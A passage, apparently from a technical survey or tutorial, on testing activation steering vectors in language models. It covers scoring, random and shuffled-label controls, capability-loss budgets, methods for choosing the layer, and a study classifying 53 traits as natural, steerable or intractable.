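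The method relies on coherence falling steadily as α rises, as Bas and Novak found for most of their 50 behaviours. In the invented example, the trait score is about 70 at a coherence target of 80, about 56 at 85, and 38 at 90. The score therefore depends heavily on the target, and changing the target could reverse the ranking of two vectors.

#### The AxBench score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, folded the trait and the quality of the text into one number. A judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept (c), instruction-following (i) and fluency (f), and the score is the harmonic mean:

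s = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three marks is 0, the score is 0. An answer that gets 2 for expressing the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33. The score therefore includes a coherence check without a separate floor.

The benchmark also uses different instructions to choose the steering strength and to test it. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers generated answers to ten instructions at 14 strengths, picked the best strength on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. Five instructions is a small sample for one concept, but averaging over 500 concepts gives a fairly precise comparison between methods.

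In early 2025, no steering method in the benchmark matched a written prompt. Averaged over four combinations of model and layer, prompting scored 0.894, the best steering method 0.543 and the mean difference 0.239. In 2026, *Steer Like the LLM* outscored prompting by training vectors for every layer to reproduce the shifts that a prompt causes in the activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. This method scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075.

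The gain came from stronger expression of the concept, and on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. A combined score can hide this trade-off. Marks of 1, 2 and 2 and marks of 2, 1 and 2 both give 1.5, although the first answer shows the concept weakly and the second only partly follows the instruction. A single number is convenient for comparing many methods, but a gate for one vector works better with separate thresholds, so that a tester can see which part failed.

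### Controls and the false passes they catch

A rise in the trait score shows that the intervention had an effect, but not that the vector's direction caused it or that the vector is worth using. Each kind of control checks for a different way a vector could pass the gate for the wrong reason.

#### Random vectors of the same length

Any large push disturbs the model, and the disturbance can look like a trait. *Leverage Is Not Reach* reports a search for a neuron that would make a model sort lists in descending order when the prompt asked for ascending order. The best candidate did so on two of twelve lists, both of which started with their largest number. Pushing along many other neurons produced the same error on the same two lists. A tester who saw only the candidate's results might have mistaken the error for a weak but real effect.

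Random vectors can be used to detect this because they change the model's activations by the same amount, but in directions unrelated to the trait. Raj drew 20 of them for each setting he tested and gave each the same length and coefficient as the CAA vector. A single random vector, as in the invented example, gives an idea of the typical disturbance but not of how much it varies from one vector to another.

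Random directions are a weak baseline, though. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given vector is typically about 0.016 in magnitude, so random vectors contain almost nothing of the trait or of anything else in the examples. If a steering vector outperforms them, the size of the added vector can't explain the result, but a confound in the examples still could.

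#### Shuffled labels

To make a shuffled-label control, the tester takes the same contrastive pairs, swaps the trait answer and its opposite in each pair with probability one half, averages the differences, and rescales the result to the original vector's length. The control detects vectors that work because of something in the examples other than the trait, such as their format or range of subjects. If vectors from shuffled pairs raise the trait score as much as the real one, the labels contributed nothing. The control can't detect a confound that always accompanies the trait, such as flattering answers always being longer, because shuffling removes the length difference along with the trait difference.

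Shuffled vectors are harder to beat than random ones, partly because they often keep some of the trait. The toy example with two pairs had differences of (2, 0, 2) and (4, 0, 2), which average to (3, 0, 2). Swapping only the first pair gives (−2, 0, −2) and (4, 0, 2), which average to (1, 0, 0). This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the original, so after rescaling it would push the model mostly in the same direction.

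More pairs don't solve the problem. Write each difference as dᵢ = v + eᵢ, where v is the average difference and eᵢ is what is peculiar to pair i, and let sᵢ be +1 or −1 at random. The shuffled vector is

(1/N) Σ sᵢdᵢ = v · (1/N) Σ sᵢ + (1/N) Σ sᵢeᵢ

As N grows, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so the trait's share of the vector stays about the same. Rescaling restores the vector's full length. Some shuffled vectors point partly towards the trait, and about as many point away from it.

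*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, August 2026) replayed 960 interventions on Qwen3-14B and found that random directions stayed nearly at right angles to the target, while shuffled controls often kept a substantial similarity to it. The paper concludes that the statistical test remains valid but that this leakage limits what the comparison can distinguish. A vector that fails to beat the shuffled controls may therefore be better than this comparison suggests. The paper recommends reporting how similar the controls are to the vector, so that readers can judge the result.

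#### Random vectors with the same off-target change

Two vectors of equal length, added to a model's activations, can change its output by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A steering vector might therefore outperform a random one simply because it has a larger effect on everything. To rule this out, the tester compares vectors that change the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

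The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, p₀, and with it, p₁:

KL = Σ p₀ · ln(p₀ / p₁)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and it is 0 when steering changes nothing. In the earlier example with three words for describing a poem, moving from α = 0 to α = 2 gives a divergence of about 0.64. Raj measured the average divergence that each CAA vector caused on 48 prompts, eight from each of the six other behaviours. He then adjusted the strength of each random vector until its divergence was within 10% of the CAA vector's, which was possible for 94.7% of the random vectors.

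All 109 of his settings did better than the controls on average. The CAA vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on held-out questions, while each of the three kinds of control shifted it by less than half a point. Controls that average near zero can still vary widely, so he also checked how often the CAA vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls, which is close to the strongest of them.

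| Control | Settings where the CAA vector beat the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|
| Random, same length | 105 of 109 (96%) |
| Random, same off-target change | 92 of 109 (84%) |
| Shuffled labels | 79 of 109 (72%) |

The shuffled labels were the hardest to beat, as expected given the leakage. This was especially true in Llama 3.1, where only 17 of 32 settings beat them, compared with 22 of 23 in Llama 2. Raj treats these figures as descriptive because 20 controls are too few for a proper significance test at this level.

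Luo and colleagues also match vectors on off-target change, and they preregistered their criteria. They audit the average effect, the effect of reversing the sign, and transfer to other settings as separate claims, and a vector must meet every requirement to pass the complete gate. Their main vectors for Qwen failed it. Vectors for changing the output language passed in both Qwen and a DeepSeek model, but all the passes were sensitive to slightly relaxing the test's statistical assumptions.

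#### A written instruction

A vector can beat every random control and still be less useful than a sentence in the prompt. A fair comparison tests the steered model against the same model with no vector and a written instruction to show the trait, using the same judge to score both. The answers from both methods must also be equally coherent, because steering can raise the trait score while making the text worse.

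*Steer Like the LLM* made this comparison for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table gives the average trait score for the three. The mean-difference vector appears twice, once at a coherence of 80 and once at the coherence the written instruction produced.

| Model | Mean difference, coherence of 80 | Mean difference, same coherence as instruction | Trained to imitate the instruction, same coherence | Written instruction |
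|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.1 | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.8 | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

In Qwen, the mean-difference vector reaches only about half the instruction's score at equal coherence, although it seems to beat the instruction by 74.8 to 71.6 at a coherence of 80. The vectors trained to imitate the instruction are at least slightly ahead of it in all three models, so the weakness is in the mean-difference vector, not in steering in general.

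Whether a vector should fail the gate for doing worse than a prompt depends on the tester's purpose. A tester choosing a way to control a model has little reason to use the weaker method. But if the goal is to learn whether a direction in the activations causes a trait, the tester can still accept the vector, because prompting the model doesn't test that direction.

The written instruction also tests whether the trait is measurable. *Leverage Is Not Reach* reports that none of 1,200 neurons in a Llama model made it answer in JSON, a structured data format. The same model produced valid JSON for all six prompts that asked for it. The model could therefore produce JSON and the detector could recognize it, so the failure was due to the neurons.

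### The behaviour–capability frontier

Coherent text can still be wrong. A steered model may write fluently while getting more questions wrong than before, and a coherence judge that has instructions to ignore correctness will not notice. In November 2026, Raj therefore replaced the coherence floor with a limit on how much ability the model could lose. For a given behaviour, he chose the coefficient by solving

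α* = arg max d · ΔB(α), subject to minₖ Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

Here ΔB(α) is the average change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, and d is +1 when the aim is to increase the behaviour and −1 when it is to reduce it. Lₖ(α) is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy on test k, and ε is the loss budget, the largest drop allowed. The formula gives the strength that moves the behaviour furthest in the intended direction while keeping the loss on every test within budget.

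The estimate is cautious because Lₖ is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Raj computed the interval by resampling the test questions 10,000 times and recalculating the change in accuracy each time. Suppose, hypothetically, that steering changes accuracy on three tests by +0.2, −0.5 and −1.4 points, and the intervals' lower ends are −0.8, −1.6 and −2.6. The lowest is −2.6, so this strength is allowed with a budget of 3 points but not 1. The strength α = 0 is always allowed, so the rule can select no steering.

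#### The design

Raj studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using the seven behaviours from the original CAA work. These are sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct (preferring to keep running), myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) and coordination with other AIs. The three protected tests were MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a scene).

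He split the data so that each question served only one purpose. For sycophancy, he used 900 examples to build the vector, 300 to choose the settings and 300 for the final test. For refusal, he had only 275, 92 and 91. He split each of the three ability tests in the same way, with about 1,500 questions to choose the settings and 1,200 to 1,500 to confirm them.

He picked the layer by its effect on the behaviour alone, then looked at the ability tests to choose among nine coefficients from −2 to 2, and froze the layer and coefficient. A frozen setting passed if, on the unseen data, the lower end of the interval for the behavioural gain was above 0 and the lower end for each ability test stayed within the budget. If a setting failed, he did not look for another.

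#### What survived

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases for each budget.

| Loss budget | Cases left unsteered | Cases steered | Survived unseen data | Share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The percentages have different denominators because the strictest budget left more than half the cases unsteered. Of all 56 cases, 16% pass with a budget of 1 point, 71% with 3 points and 77% with 5. Raising the budget from 1 point to 3 therefore makes far more vectors usable, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds few.

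The behavioural effect usually persisted on unseen data. Across the 109 distinct settings, the average gain was 12.5 points on the data used for choosing and 12.4 points on the unseen data. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their behavioural effect, but only 9 stayed within the ability budget. At 3 points, 48 of 55 kept the effect, 44 stayed within budget, and 40 did both.

Part of the trouble at 1 point is statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose that steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, half of them for the better and half for the worse. The model has lost nothing overall, but the lower end of the interval is still about 1.0 point below zero:

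1.96 × √(0.04 / 1,500) ≈ 0.010

A harmless vector would therefore be right at the edge of the budget, and a new set of questions could easily put it over. Choosing the strongest coefficient that fits the budget makes this worse, because it favours settings that only just fit, some of them by luck. Larger test sets would narrow the intervals and make a 1-point budget more meaningful.

The models also differed, so a threshold that suits one may be too strict or too loose for another. At 1 point, Mistral kept 4 of its 5 steered cases and Llama 2 kept none of its 3. At 3 points, Mistral kept the smallest share, 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 the largest, 12 of 14.

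The rule is strict about ability but accepts any behavioural gain that is reliably above zero, so a vector that moves the probability by 2 points can pass as easily as one that moves it by 30. The invented rule, which requires a gain of at least 30 points, would reject the 2-point vector. The frontier also scores behaviour only on multiple-choice questions and protects performance only on the three tests in the formula.

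## Choosing the layer

A tester has to choose a layer as well as a coefficient. The contrastive subtraction can use any layer's activations, so a 32-layer model yields 32 candidate vectors for flattery. The trait can pass the test at one layer and fail it at another.

### Why middle layers tend to work

The usual advice is to steer near the middle of the network. In the early layers, the model has not yet combined the words into a concept such as flattery, so the contrastive vector captures little of it. In the last layers, the concept is present, but the next token is nearly determined and few computations remain through which steering can change the model's behaviour.

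The first half of this account has good support. Refusal in Llama 2 separated only after several layers, and *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B by projecting the activations for harmful and harmless requests onto a single direction. The two groups overlapped near zero in early layers, formed tight clusters on opposite sides of zero in middle layers, and remained separated by a smaller gap in late layers. The effect of steering also depends on depth. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama towards conscientiousness one layer at a time. Steering early layers left the score near the baseline, steering layer 15 raised it, and steering some other layers lowered it below the baseline.

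There is less evidence that steering at a late layer leaves too little computation to process the push. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports better results from steering Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 of 80 than at layer 50. The researchers hypothesize that the earlier push gives later layers more chance to process it. They also note that the extra computation may let the model correct the push, which would be a disadvantage for the tester.

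*From Behavior to Mechanism* used the same reasoning to choose layer 40 of the same model. A probe predicted whether the model was about to ask a clarifying question instead of answering. Its accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 (chance is 0.5) and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Probe accuracy was therefore no basis for preferring layer 40 to layer 76, and the study chose layer 40 because that left half the network after it to act on the vector. Steering at layer 40 raised the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86% at α = 12 and cut it to 0% at α = −12. But the study didn't add the vector at any other layer, so we can't tell whether layer 76 would have done worse.

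Raj measured how far a vector for one behaviour moved the other six when applied at equal relative strength at seven depths, between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through four models. The average shift was about 3.6 percentage points at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths. This suggests that the models respond most to steering just before the middle, although the test measured spillover onto other behaviours, not the intended effect.

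Some traits may need little computation after the steered layer. *Steer Like the LLM* steers Mistral 7B at layer 29 of 32 to make it write in capital letters, but at layer 16 for many other formatting instructions. Writing in capitals depends mostly on which version of a word the model picks at the end, so steering at a late layer could be enough.

### How far the best layer varies

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers compare positions by fractional depth:

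δ = ℓ / (L − 1)

A layer's depth is ℓ/(L − 1), where L is the number of layers and ℓ is the layer's number, counting from 0. The first layer has a depth of 0 and the last a depth of 1. Layer 13 of 32 has a depth of 13/31, or 0.42. Some papers count from 1, which shifts every layer number by one.

Raj selected a layer for each of seven behaviours in four models:

| Model | Number of layers | Selected layers | Fractional depth |
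|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

The layers selected for different behaviours are close together within a model. In Llama 2, the best layer was 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviours. The differences between models are larger, even when layers are expressed as a fraction of model depth. A fraction of 0.42 works for Llama 2, but in Qwen2.5 it corresponds to layer 11, six layers before the earliest one that Raj selected.

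*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* covers more traits (53). The best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3-8B, followed by 25, and most often 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Those models have 36 and 24 layers, so the most common choices are about 0.57 and 0.65 of the way through them. The paper concludes that no layer is best for every model. Its full grid had only five layers per trait, so the best layer could lie between two of them.

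Other work finds more variation between concepts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the effective region depends heavily on the concept, and that testing every concept at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when a strong vector exists at another layer. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found in *Where to Steer* that the best layer can also change from one prompt to the next. They trained a predictor to choose the layer for each input, and it consistently beat fixed layers, including on inputs unlike its training data. An ordinary sweep therefore finds only the layer that works best on average over its prompts.

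By contrast, Frising and Balcells (2025) saw no systematic difference when they varied the layer at which they added a steering vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, and fitted a direction for each trait to the resulting scores. Their steering worked reliably only when the model had to choose from a list of statements, and had limited influence on open-ended text, so any differences between layers may have been too small to notice. They also added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, and in their main method they added it at all layers at once. The layer did matter for the directions themselves, which distinguished adjectives for opposite personalities best in middle to late layers. The result is a reason to check whether the layer matters for a given vector and model.

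### Sweeping by steering effect

The most direct way to choose a layer is to steer at every candidate and keep the one with the largest effect. Raj did this in four steps, measuring the probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour:

1. Add the vector at every layer with α = −1 and α = +1.
2. Find the layer where the two scores differ most.
3. Take the nine layers centred on it, and try nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each.
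4. For each of the nine layers, add the largest increase from any positive coefficient to the largest decrease from any negative one. Select the layer with the highest sum.

In an invented example, steering at layer 13 can raise sycophancy by 10 points and lower it by 20, while steering at layer 14 can raise it by 18 and lower it by 5. The rule adds the two effects, giving 30 for layer 13 and 23 for layer 14, so it selects layer 13. Layer 14 would be better for testing only whether the vector induces sycophancy. The rule suits a study that steers in both directions, but an ordinary steering gate should count only the increases.

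The first scan also uses the same coefficients at every layer, so it compares layers at unequal relative strengths. The third step partly corrects this by trying nine coefficients, but only for layers inside the window. Raj also chose the layer before applying his limit on lost ability, so another layer might have offered a better compromise.

For a 32-layer model, the procedure needs about 136 passes over the validation questions for each behaviour, two at each of 32 layers and then eight at each of nine. Each pass is quick because it requires only the probabilities of two answers. Sweeping with free text takes far longer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* generated and judged answers for 30 combinations of layer and coefficient per trait, which took 9.6 hours on one GPU for Qwen3-8B and 12.6 hours for gpt-oss-20b.

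An open-source toolkit for trait vectors automates a smaller sweep. It chooses the layer by the best evidence available, in this order:

1. the steering effect, which is the largest rise in trait score that leaves the text coherent;
2. how well the vector separates contrasting examples of a different kind from those that built it;
3. how well it separates the 10% of the original examples that the toolkit held out.

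Steering comes first because it is the only one of the three that tests whether the vector changes the model's behavior. For each layer between 30% and 60% of the model's depth, the toolkit first scales the vector to the length of a typical activation. It then adjusts the strength five times, raising it by 30% if coherence is above 77 and lowering it by 15% otherwise. With the default five questions, this takes roughly 250 answers for a 32-layer model.

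The default range would miss all the layers that Raj selected in Qwen2.5 and the most common best layer in gpt-oss-20b, because they lie beyond 60% depth. Five questions also make comparisons between neighbouring layers noisy.

### Choosing by separation

An approach that needs less compute is to reuse the activations that produced the vector and choose the layer where the two sets of examples are furthest apart. The usual measure is the discriminability index, d′, which is the gap between the two averages along the steering direction divided by the standard deviation within each set. If the averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used this measure to predict which behaviours can be steered at a fixed layer.

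Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′ to choose the layer instead. They took five of the CAA behaviours in three models and ran a full sweep over 22 layers and five strengths, which made 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model. They then checked how much of the sweep's best gain they could recover by steering only at the layer with the highest d′ (5 runs), or at the top three (15 runs). The figures are medians over the combinations of model and behaviour:

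| Test, and where the vector came from | Top layer by d′ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

For vectors averaged over the whole answer, as in the persona-vector recipe, steering at three layers chosen by d′ had about the same median result as a full sweep, with a seventh of the compute. Some individual results were worse. In multiple choice, steering Gemma 2 9B towards hallucination reached 96% at the best layer but 76% at the best of the three chosen layers. In free text, the survival-instinct score for Llama 3.1 was 0.76 out of 1 with the full sweep and 0.50 with the three chosen layers.

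The sweep also started at layer 10, because previous work had found little effect in earlier layers. The researchers therefore used the index only to choose among layers that were already promising, and they did not compare its choices with randomly chosen layers.

#### Discriminative layer selection

In January 2026, Dang and Ngo introduced discriminative layer selection, which uses separation to choose which layers to steer. They compute a mean-difference direction at each layer, then use for the whole model the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the others. At each layer, they project the average activation of each set onto this direction, and they steer only the layers where the two projections have opposite signs.

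For example, a layer with average projections of 4 and −3 qualifies, while a layer with 5 and 1 does not. Because the rule depends on the signs of the averages, a layer with 0.1 and −0.1 would also qualify, even though the sets barely differ there, and a layer with 9 and 1 would not. Dang and Ngo argue that text collapses because of steering at layers that fail the test. Their main comparisons don't isolate the effect of the layer rule, because their method also rotates activations instead of adding a vector.

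#### Checking for the right word

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* converts each layer's activation into token scores, using the step normally applied to the last layer's output. The better this picks out the right token, the more promising the layer is for steering. Across 24 groups of concepts in five models, the rank correlation between this measure and how well each layer steered was between 0.63 and 0.92. In both Gemma 2 2B and OLMo-2-1B, steering at the recommended layer redirected the model's completions, while steering at the middle layer had no effect.

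The usual advice clearly fails, at least for the named entities in that demonstration. But the method requires a concept that corresponds to a single correct token, and Hundia and colleagues point out that sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility have no such token.

### TopoSteer's geometric score

Nguyen and colleagues argue that separation is the wrong measure. Because a mean-difference vector averages the differences within pairs, they proposed in November 2026 to score a layer by how those differences are spread out. Their method, TopoSteer, first rescales every entry of the activations so that layers are comparable. It then treats each pair's difference as a point, joins all the points with the shortest possible set of lines, and chooses the layer where the total length of the lines is greatest.

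Suppose activations had one entry, the candid answers were all at 0, and three flattering answers were at 1, 2 and 3. The differences are 1, 2 and 3, and the lines joining them have a total length of 2. At another layer, the candid answers are still at 0 but the flattering answers are at 0, 2 and 4, which gives a length of 4. The steering vector is 2 at both layers. If we leave out the rescaling, TopoSteer favors the second layer and separation favors the first, because one flattering answer at the second layer has the same activation as the candid ones.

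The TopoSteer paper proves that the two scores move in opposite directions as examples become more varied around fixed averages. The proof shows that the methods can disagree, but not that TopoSteer is right when they do. Widely spread differences would normally suggest that a single vector represents the examples less well, so the evidence for TopoSteer has to come from its experiments.

Those experiments used five models and six personality tasks with yes/no answers. Each vector was built from about 700 pairs and tested on 100 separate examples. The table shows the probability of the answer that matches the trait, averaged over all five models, when each method chose one, two or three layers. LayerNavigator is an earlier method that combines separation with how consistently the pairs' differences point in the same direction.

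| How the layers were chosen | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Separation alone | 76.5% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% | 79.9% | 78.9% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| TopoSteer, differences scaled to length 1 | 79.2% | 83.1% | 82.2% |

The average was 75.3% without steering. Choosing a layer by separation alone did no better than choosing one at random, which makes the lack of a random baseline in the d′ study more of a concern. The scaled version of TopoSteer has the best averages, but most of its lead comes from Qwen2.5-3B. Without that model, it beats LayerNavigator by only 0.1 points with one layer and 0.7 with three.

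The two approaches can choose very different layers. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, with three layers steered, LayerNavigator chose 21 to 23 and scored 51.6%, while the scaled TopoSteer chose 33 to 35, the last three in the model, and scored 84.9%. On the usual account, steering such late layers should have little effect. Steering at layers 21 to 23 may have damaged the model, which could explain a score so close to chance on yes/no questions. Steering the last layers can also change the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, without necessarily changing the model's behavior in longer answers.

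Nguyen and colleagues also compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, a selector that learns from actual steering results which layers to use for each prompt. Averaged over one to three layers, W2S-Multi scored 81.3% and the unscaled TopoSteer 78.9%. W2S-Multi took 15.9 minutes for all six tasks and TopoSteer took 8.4. On short yes/no questions, using steering results therefore gained 2.4 points for a few more minutes of computing. The geometric scores are more useful with free text, where a full sweep takes hours. A tester can use them there to pick a few layers, then steer at each.

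### One layer or several

Steering at two layers beat steering at one for every method in the table above, while adding a third layer usually left the score unchanged or lowered it. Some of the gain from the second layer may come from stronger steering, because each layer adds another vector at α = 1. These vectors accumulate in the residual stream, so if the vectors at neighbouring layers are similar, adding one at each of layers 13, 14 and 15 is close to adding one vector with α = 3. A fair test would compare two layers at α = 1 with one layer at α = 2, or compare one-layer and two-layer steering at equal coherence.

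Later vectors may also fit less well once an earlier vector has changed the activations. Nguyen and colleagues tried recomputing the vectors and scores after adding each one. Recomputing slightly lowered the average for the scaled TopoSteer, to 82.5% for two layers and 81.4% for three, and required a new pass over all the examples for every layer.

Steering at every layer can lower accuracy. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026), which changes individual neurons instead of adding a vector, describes a 36-layer model with a baseline accuracy of 31.56%. Intervening at all layers lowered accuracy to 29.41%, while intervening at only the 21 layers that had each helped on validation questions raised it to 32.92%, a gain of 1.36 points. Intervening at layer 18 alone, the best single layer, had raised accuracy by 1.17 points in validation, so the other 20 layers contributed very little.

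*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) also filters the layers. It uses each layer's vector to classify the examples used to build that vector, and steers at that layer only if the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, is above 0.7. A vector will usually classify its own examples well, so testing on held-out examples would be a stricter filter.

In a gate, steering at a single layer makes a failure easier to interpret. With several layers, the tester can't tell whether one bad layer spoiled the others or the combined steering was too strong.

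### Choosing the layer on the test prompts

Picking the best layer from a sweep inflates its score, just as picking the best coefficient does. Suppose steering at any of 22 layers raises true accuracy to 70%, and the tester scores each layer on 50 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the scores were independent, the highest would average about 82%, which is 12 points too high. The real bias is smaller because all the layers answer the same questions and neighbouring layers behave alike, but sweeping over coefficients as well increases it.

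The remedy is again a final test on unseen prompts. Hundia and colleagues chose the layer and strength on validation questions and reported accuracy on separate ones, but each set had only 50 questions, so differences of a few points between layers mean little. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) went further in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, a study of bias in automated decisions such as credit scoring. They chose the layer using texts with varying degrees of gendered language, then tested the vector on loan applications and other cases from a different domain.

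Separation scores avoid this problem if they use only the examples used to build the vector, because test results then can't influence the choice of layer. The problem returns if the researcher tries several scores and reports the one whose layer steered best.

Choosing the layer by its result can also distort comparisons between models. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, the researchers tried two layers of Gemma 2 27B and kept layer 22 because the model resisted steering more often there. They also chose Llama's layer 33 after seeing results and acknowledge that this could introduce bias, although they settled on the layer before their main experiments. Each model's rate of resistance is therefore closer to the highest the researchers could find than to a typical value.

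## Measuring traits a model already has or was trained to have

A steering gate normally tests a vector, but it can also measure the model if the tester fixes the recipe, layers, strengths and thresholds and changes only the trait. This can separate traits the model shows without steering, traits it shows only when steered, and traits the method fails to raise. A tester can also build a vector from the difference between a trained model and the model it started from. Adding that vector to the starting model may show what the training changed.

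### What a flat result can mean

When a vector fails to raise a trait, the baseline helps to explain why:

| Baseline score | Change under steering | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Large rise | The model can show the trait but doesn't by default, or any push of that size raises the score |
| High | Little change | The model already shows the trait, so the score has little room to rise |
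| Low | Little change | The model lacks the trait, or the method missed it |
| High | Large fall | The push damaged the answers, or the vector points the wrong way |

The third row, a flat result at a low baseline, is the hardest to interpret because a fault anywhere in the procedure can produce it. The vector may contain a confound, the tester may have steered at the wrong layer or strength, or the questions may give the model no opportunity to show the trait. This result is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the trait.

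### A map of 53 traits

The largest attempt to sort traits in this way is *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, from July 2026, which covers 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen describe how a clinician might talk to a patient, such as showing empathy or reading a disorder into ordinary distress. Another 19 are general traits such as sycophancy and sarcasm, eight concern teaching young children, and nine concern work as an AI agent.

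The researchers built a persona vector for each trait and steered with coefficients from 0 to 2.5 at several layers. Two numbers determine the label. The baseline B is the average trait score without steering, from 0 to 100. The gain Δ is the change between no steering and the strongest steering, averaged over the layers:

Δ = (1/|L|) Σ [s_ℓ(2.5) − s_ℓ(0)]

Here L is the set of layers tested, |L| is how many there are, and s_ℓ(α) is the average score when steering at layer ℓ with coefficient α. The rules are:

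- A trait is natural if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- It is steerable if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, and the score tends to rise with strength at one layer or more.
- It is intractable if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the recipe gives no usable vector.

These rules don't cover a trait that has a high baseline and still rises by more than 10 points. One example is optimism in gpt-oss-20b, which has a baseline of 76.0 and gains 10.3 points. The paper counts it as steerable.

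| Domain | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |
| All | 28 / 24 / 1 | | 18 / 29 / 5 | |

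The gpt-oss-20b column covers 52 traits because the recipe produced no vector for "evil", although this doesn't prove that the trait can't be induced.

Both models show the same six clinician traits by default, including empathy, trustworthiness and admitting uncertainty. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 traits as desirable and ten as undesirable, and all six default traits were among the desirable ones. The researchers conclude that a model's defaults follow the norms of its training, while steering mostly brings out departures from them. Steering increased hyperbole the most in both models, by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. The study did not compare either model with a version from before its training, so the link to training is inferred from one expert's ratings.

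#### What the labels depend on

Whether a trait counts as natural depends on the questions used to test it. One question for humour is "Tell me a joke", which any obliging model will answer with humour. The agent questions describe a situation and ask how the model would proceed, so a high score for "ethical" or "collaborative" is based on what the model says it would do. There is reason for caution about such scores, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that a vector can change what a model reports about its risk-taking without changing the risks it takes.

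The gain can also be low even when a vector works. Suppose steering raises a trait by 45 points at one of five layers and changes it by 2, 0, −3 and 1 at the other four. The average gain is 9, so a trait with a low baseline would count as intractable despite the strong effect at one layer. The formula also uses only the strongest coefficient, 2.5. Bas and Novak found that trait scores often peak at low or moderate strengths and then fall, so a trait that follows this pattern could look intractable at 2.5.

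The rules give a drop in a trait's score the same label as a gain of zero. Adding the humour vector to gpt-oss-20b lowered its humour score by 27 points, and adding the vector for emotional containment (staying steady when a patient is upset) lowered the score for that trait by 15. A drop of 27 points suggests a faulty vector or damaged answers rather than a ceiling.

When the researchers moved the baseline cut-off to 65 or 75, no labels changed in either model. Moving the gain cut-off to 5 or 15 changed up to ten labels per model, nearly a fifth of them. Noise in the scores matters less. For the 22 traits with complete records, each average came from about 200 answers with a typical standard deviation of 15. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on a gain at one layer would be about 3 points, or about 9 for the noisiest combinations.

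The lack of controls is more serious. The study used no random vectors of the same length and no shuffled labels, as the researchers acknowledge, and the rules set no minimum for coherence. A "steerable" label therefore doesn't show that the vector's direction caused the rise. The 39-point gain for hallucination in Qwen3-8B is the most doubtful, since Raj saw hallucination rise whether he added or subtracted the vector. The lack of controls affects the natural labels less because they depend mainly on the unsteered score.

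#### A cheaper screen
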